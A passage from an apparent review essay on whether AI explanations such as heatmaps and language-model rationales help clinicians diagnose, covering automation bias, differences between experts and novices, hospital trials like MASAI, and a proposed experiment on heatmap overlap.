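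### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. It can make a clinician report something that isn't there or miss something that is. In Rainey and colleagues' study, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and radiographers' by 4.3. For one abnormal examination, the model gave the wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

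Many people hope that explanations will protect clinicians from such errors. The largest direct test is a randomised survey that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

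Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not reduce the drop.

The explanations showed what influenced the model's predictions, not where an expert had marked disease, and they should have made the bias easy to notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A misplaced heatmap is supposed to warn clinicians that a prediction is unreliable, but these clinicians did not recover from the model's errors even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place.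 They may not have known how to interpret the explanations, or they may have assumed that the AI had found a connection they hadn't thought of.

A pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had similar results with specialists. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when they consulted a correct suggestion and wrong 72% of the time when they consulted an incorrect one. They looked at the heatmap frequently, often before the suggestion, but their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

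One proposed remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence for it is mixed. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds while the AI's reliability fell from 90% to zero. In the final stage, physicians who had formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study used heart sounds rather than images, and a sudden collapse in reliability is unusual, but the result is a reason not to assume that the remedy works.

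The harm from automation bias is less well established than the headline figures imply. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found that it came from single studies or ones with limited designs. These studies show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, including physicians trained in how AI works, but they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

### Experts and novices

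Novices have more to gain from an explanation because they are more likely to need help finding the disease, but they are also less able to recognise a bad explanation. The chest X-ray study found a clear benefit only for non-radiologists. Rainey and colleagues found that students changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for radiographers. Being more willing to change their minds is an advantage for students if the advice is usually right.

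A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Xu and colleagues compared clinicians with lay people. The researchers showed participants an AI's prediction about a skin condition with either a confidence value alone or one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap or text from a language model (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, 2026).

All the explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because lay people deferred to the AI. The language model's written explanations raised their confidence even when the prediction was wrong. Clinicians were less likely than lay people to accept wrong predictions, and they did best with no explanation.

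This is the clearest result against showing explanations to experts, but the difference between the two groups may reflect their tasks as well as their expertise. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Xu and colleagues also found that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before making their own assessment, which supports the remedy that failed in the heart-sound study.

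The type of explanation can affect even experts' decisions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations from language models on radiologists. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of their study, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The list was the more familiar format, so an explanation that resembles normal practice is not necessarily safe.

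Other evidence suggests that the AI's reliability matters more than the format of its explanations. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four formats, including decision trees and highlighted text, with 22 general practitioners who diagnosed lung conditions with the help of a conversational AI. The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so no explanation could have improved it much.

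The wider literature looks more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. Of these 53, 38 found benefits and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or over-reliance. Some studies found both. The benefits include better interpretability, which does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

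### From reader studies to hospitals

Explanations have not yet made clinicians noticeably faster. In the brain-scan trial, correct advice with annotations saved 1.81 seconds per scan compared with no AI, but the interval included zero. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians took an average of 17.2 seconds per image with the AI's answer and 19.6 seconds with the explanation, and this difference was also not significant. The time spent checking an explanation could cancel any time saved in searching the image.

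Reader studies are also short. Over months, clinicians might learn which heatmaps to ignore, or they might stop checking the heatmaps. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which, after doctors had used AI routinely, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes could have contributed.

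Large trials with patients show that AI can help. Sánchez reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised almost 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. But because the trial compared AI-supported screening as a whole with standard practice, it doesn't show whether radiologists would have done as well if the AI had not marked the images.

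### Whether better overlap leads to better decisions

None of these experiments measured whether clinicians made better decisions when a heatmap overlapped the disease more closely. Rainey and colleagues could have done so, because a fracture has a location, but they did not score their heatmaps against reference annotations. Nicolson and colleagues did not compute an overlap score either, and a fetus's age has no single region to mark. The chest X-ray study used only correct marks, so it had no incorrect ones for comparison.

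Jabbour and colleagues came closest, because their biased models produced explanations that highlighted irrelevant areas. They found that these highlights did not protect clinicians from bad predictions. But because the predictions changed along with the explanations, the study could not measure how much better-placed highlights would help clinicians when the predictions were good.

Correlating overlap with readers' accuracy wouldn't show whether heatmaps improve clinicians' decisions. A large effusion tends to get a high IoU, and radiologists usually recognise it without help, so overlap and accuracy would rise together even if nobody looked at the heatmaps.

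A better experiment would vary the heatmap while keeping the case and the AI's answer the same. For each image with the disease, researchers could prepare one heatmap with high overlap and one with low overlap, then randomly assign readers to see one of them. The low-overlap version could be the high-overlap heatmap moved to another part of the chest, so that both have the same size, shape and colours. A third group would see only the AI's answer.

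The experiment would also need false alarms, which have no annotation for the heat to overlap. Researchers could instead place the heat either where the reported disease usually occurs or somewhere implausible. If readers accepted more false alarms when the heat was in a plausible place, the same property that produces a high overlap score on real disease would also be causing errors. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, well-placed heat would improve accuracy only if the increase in readers' acceptance rate for right answers were more than a quarter of the increase for wrong ones.
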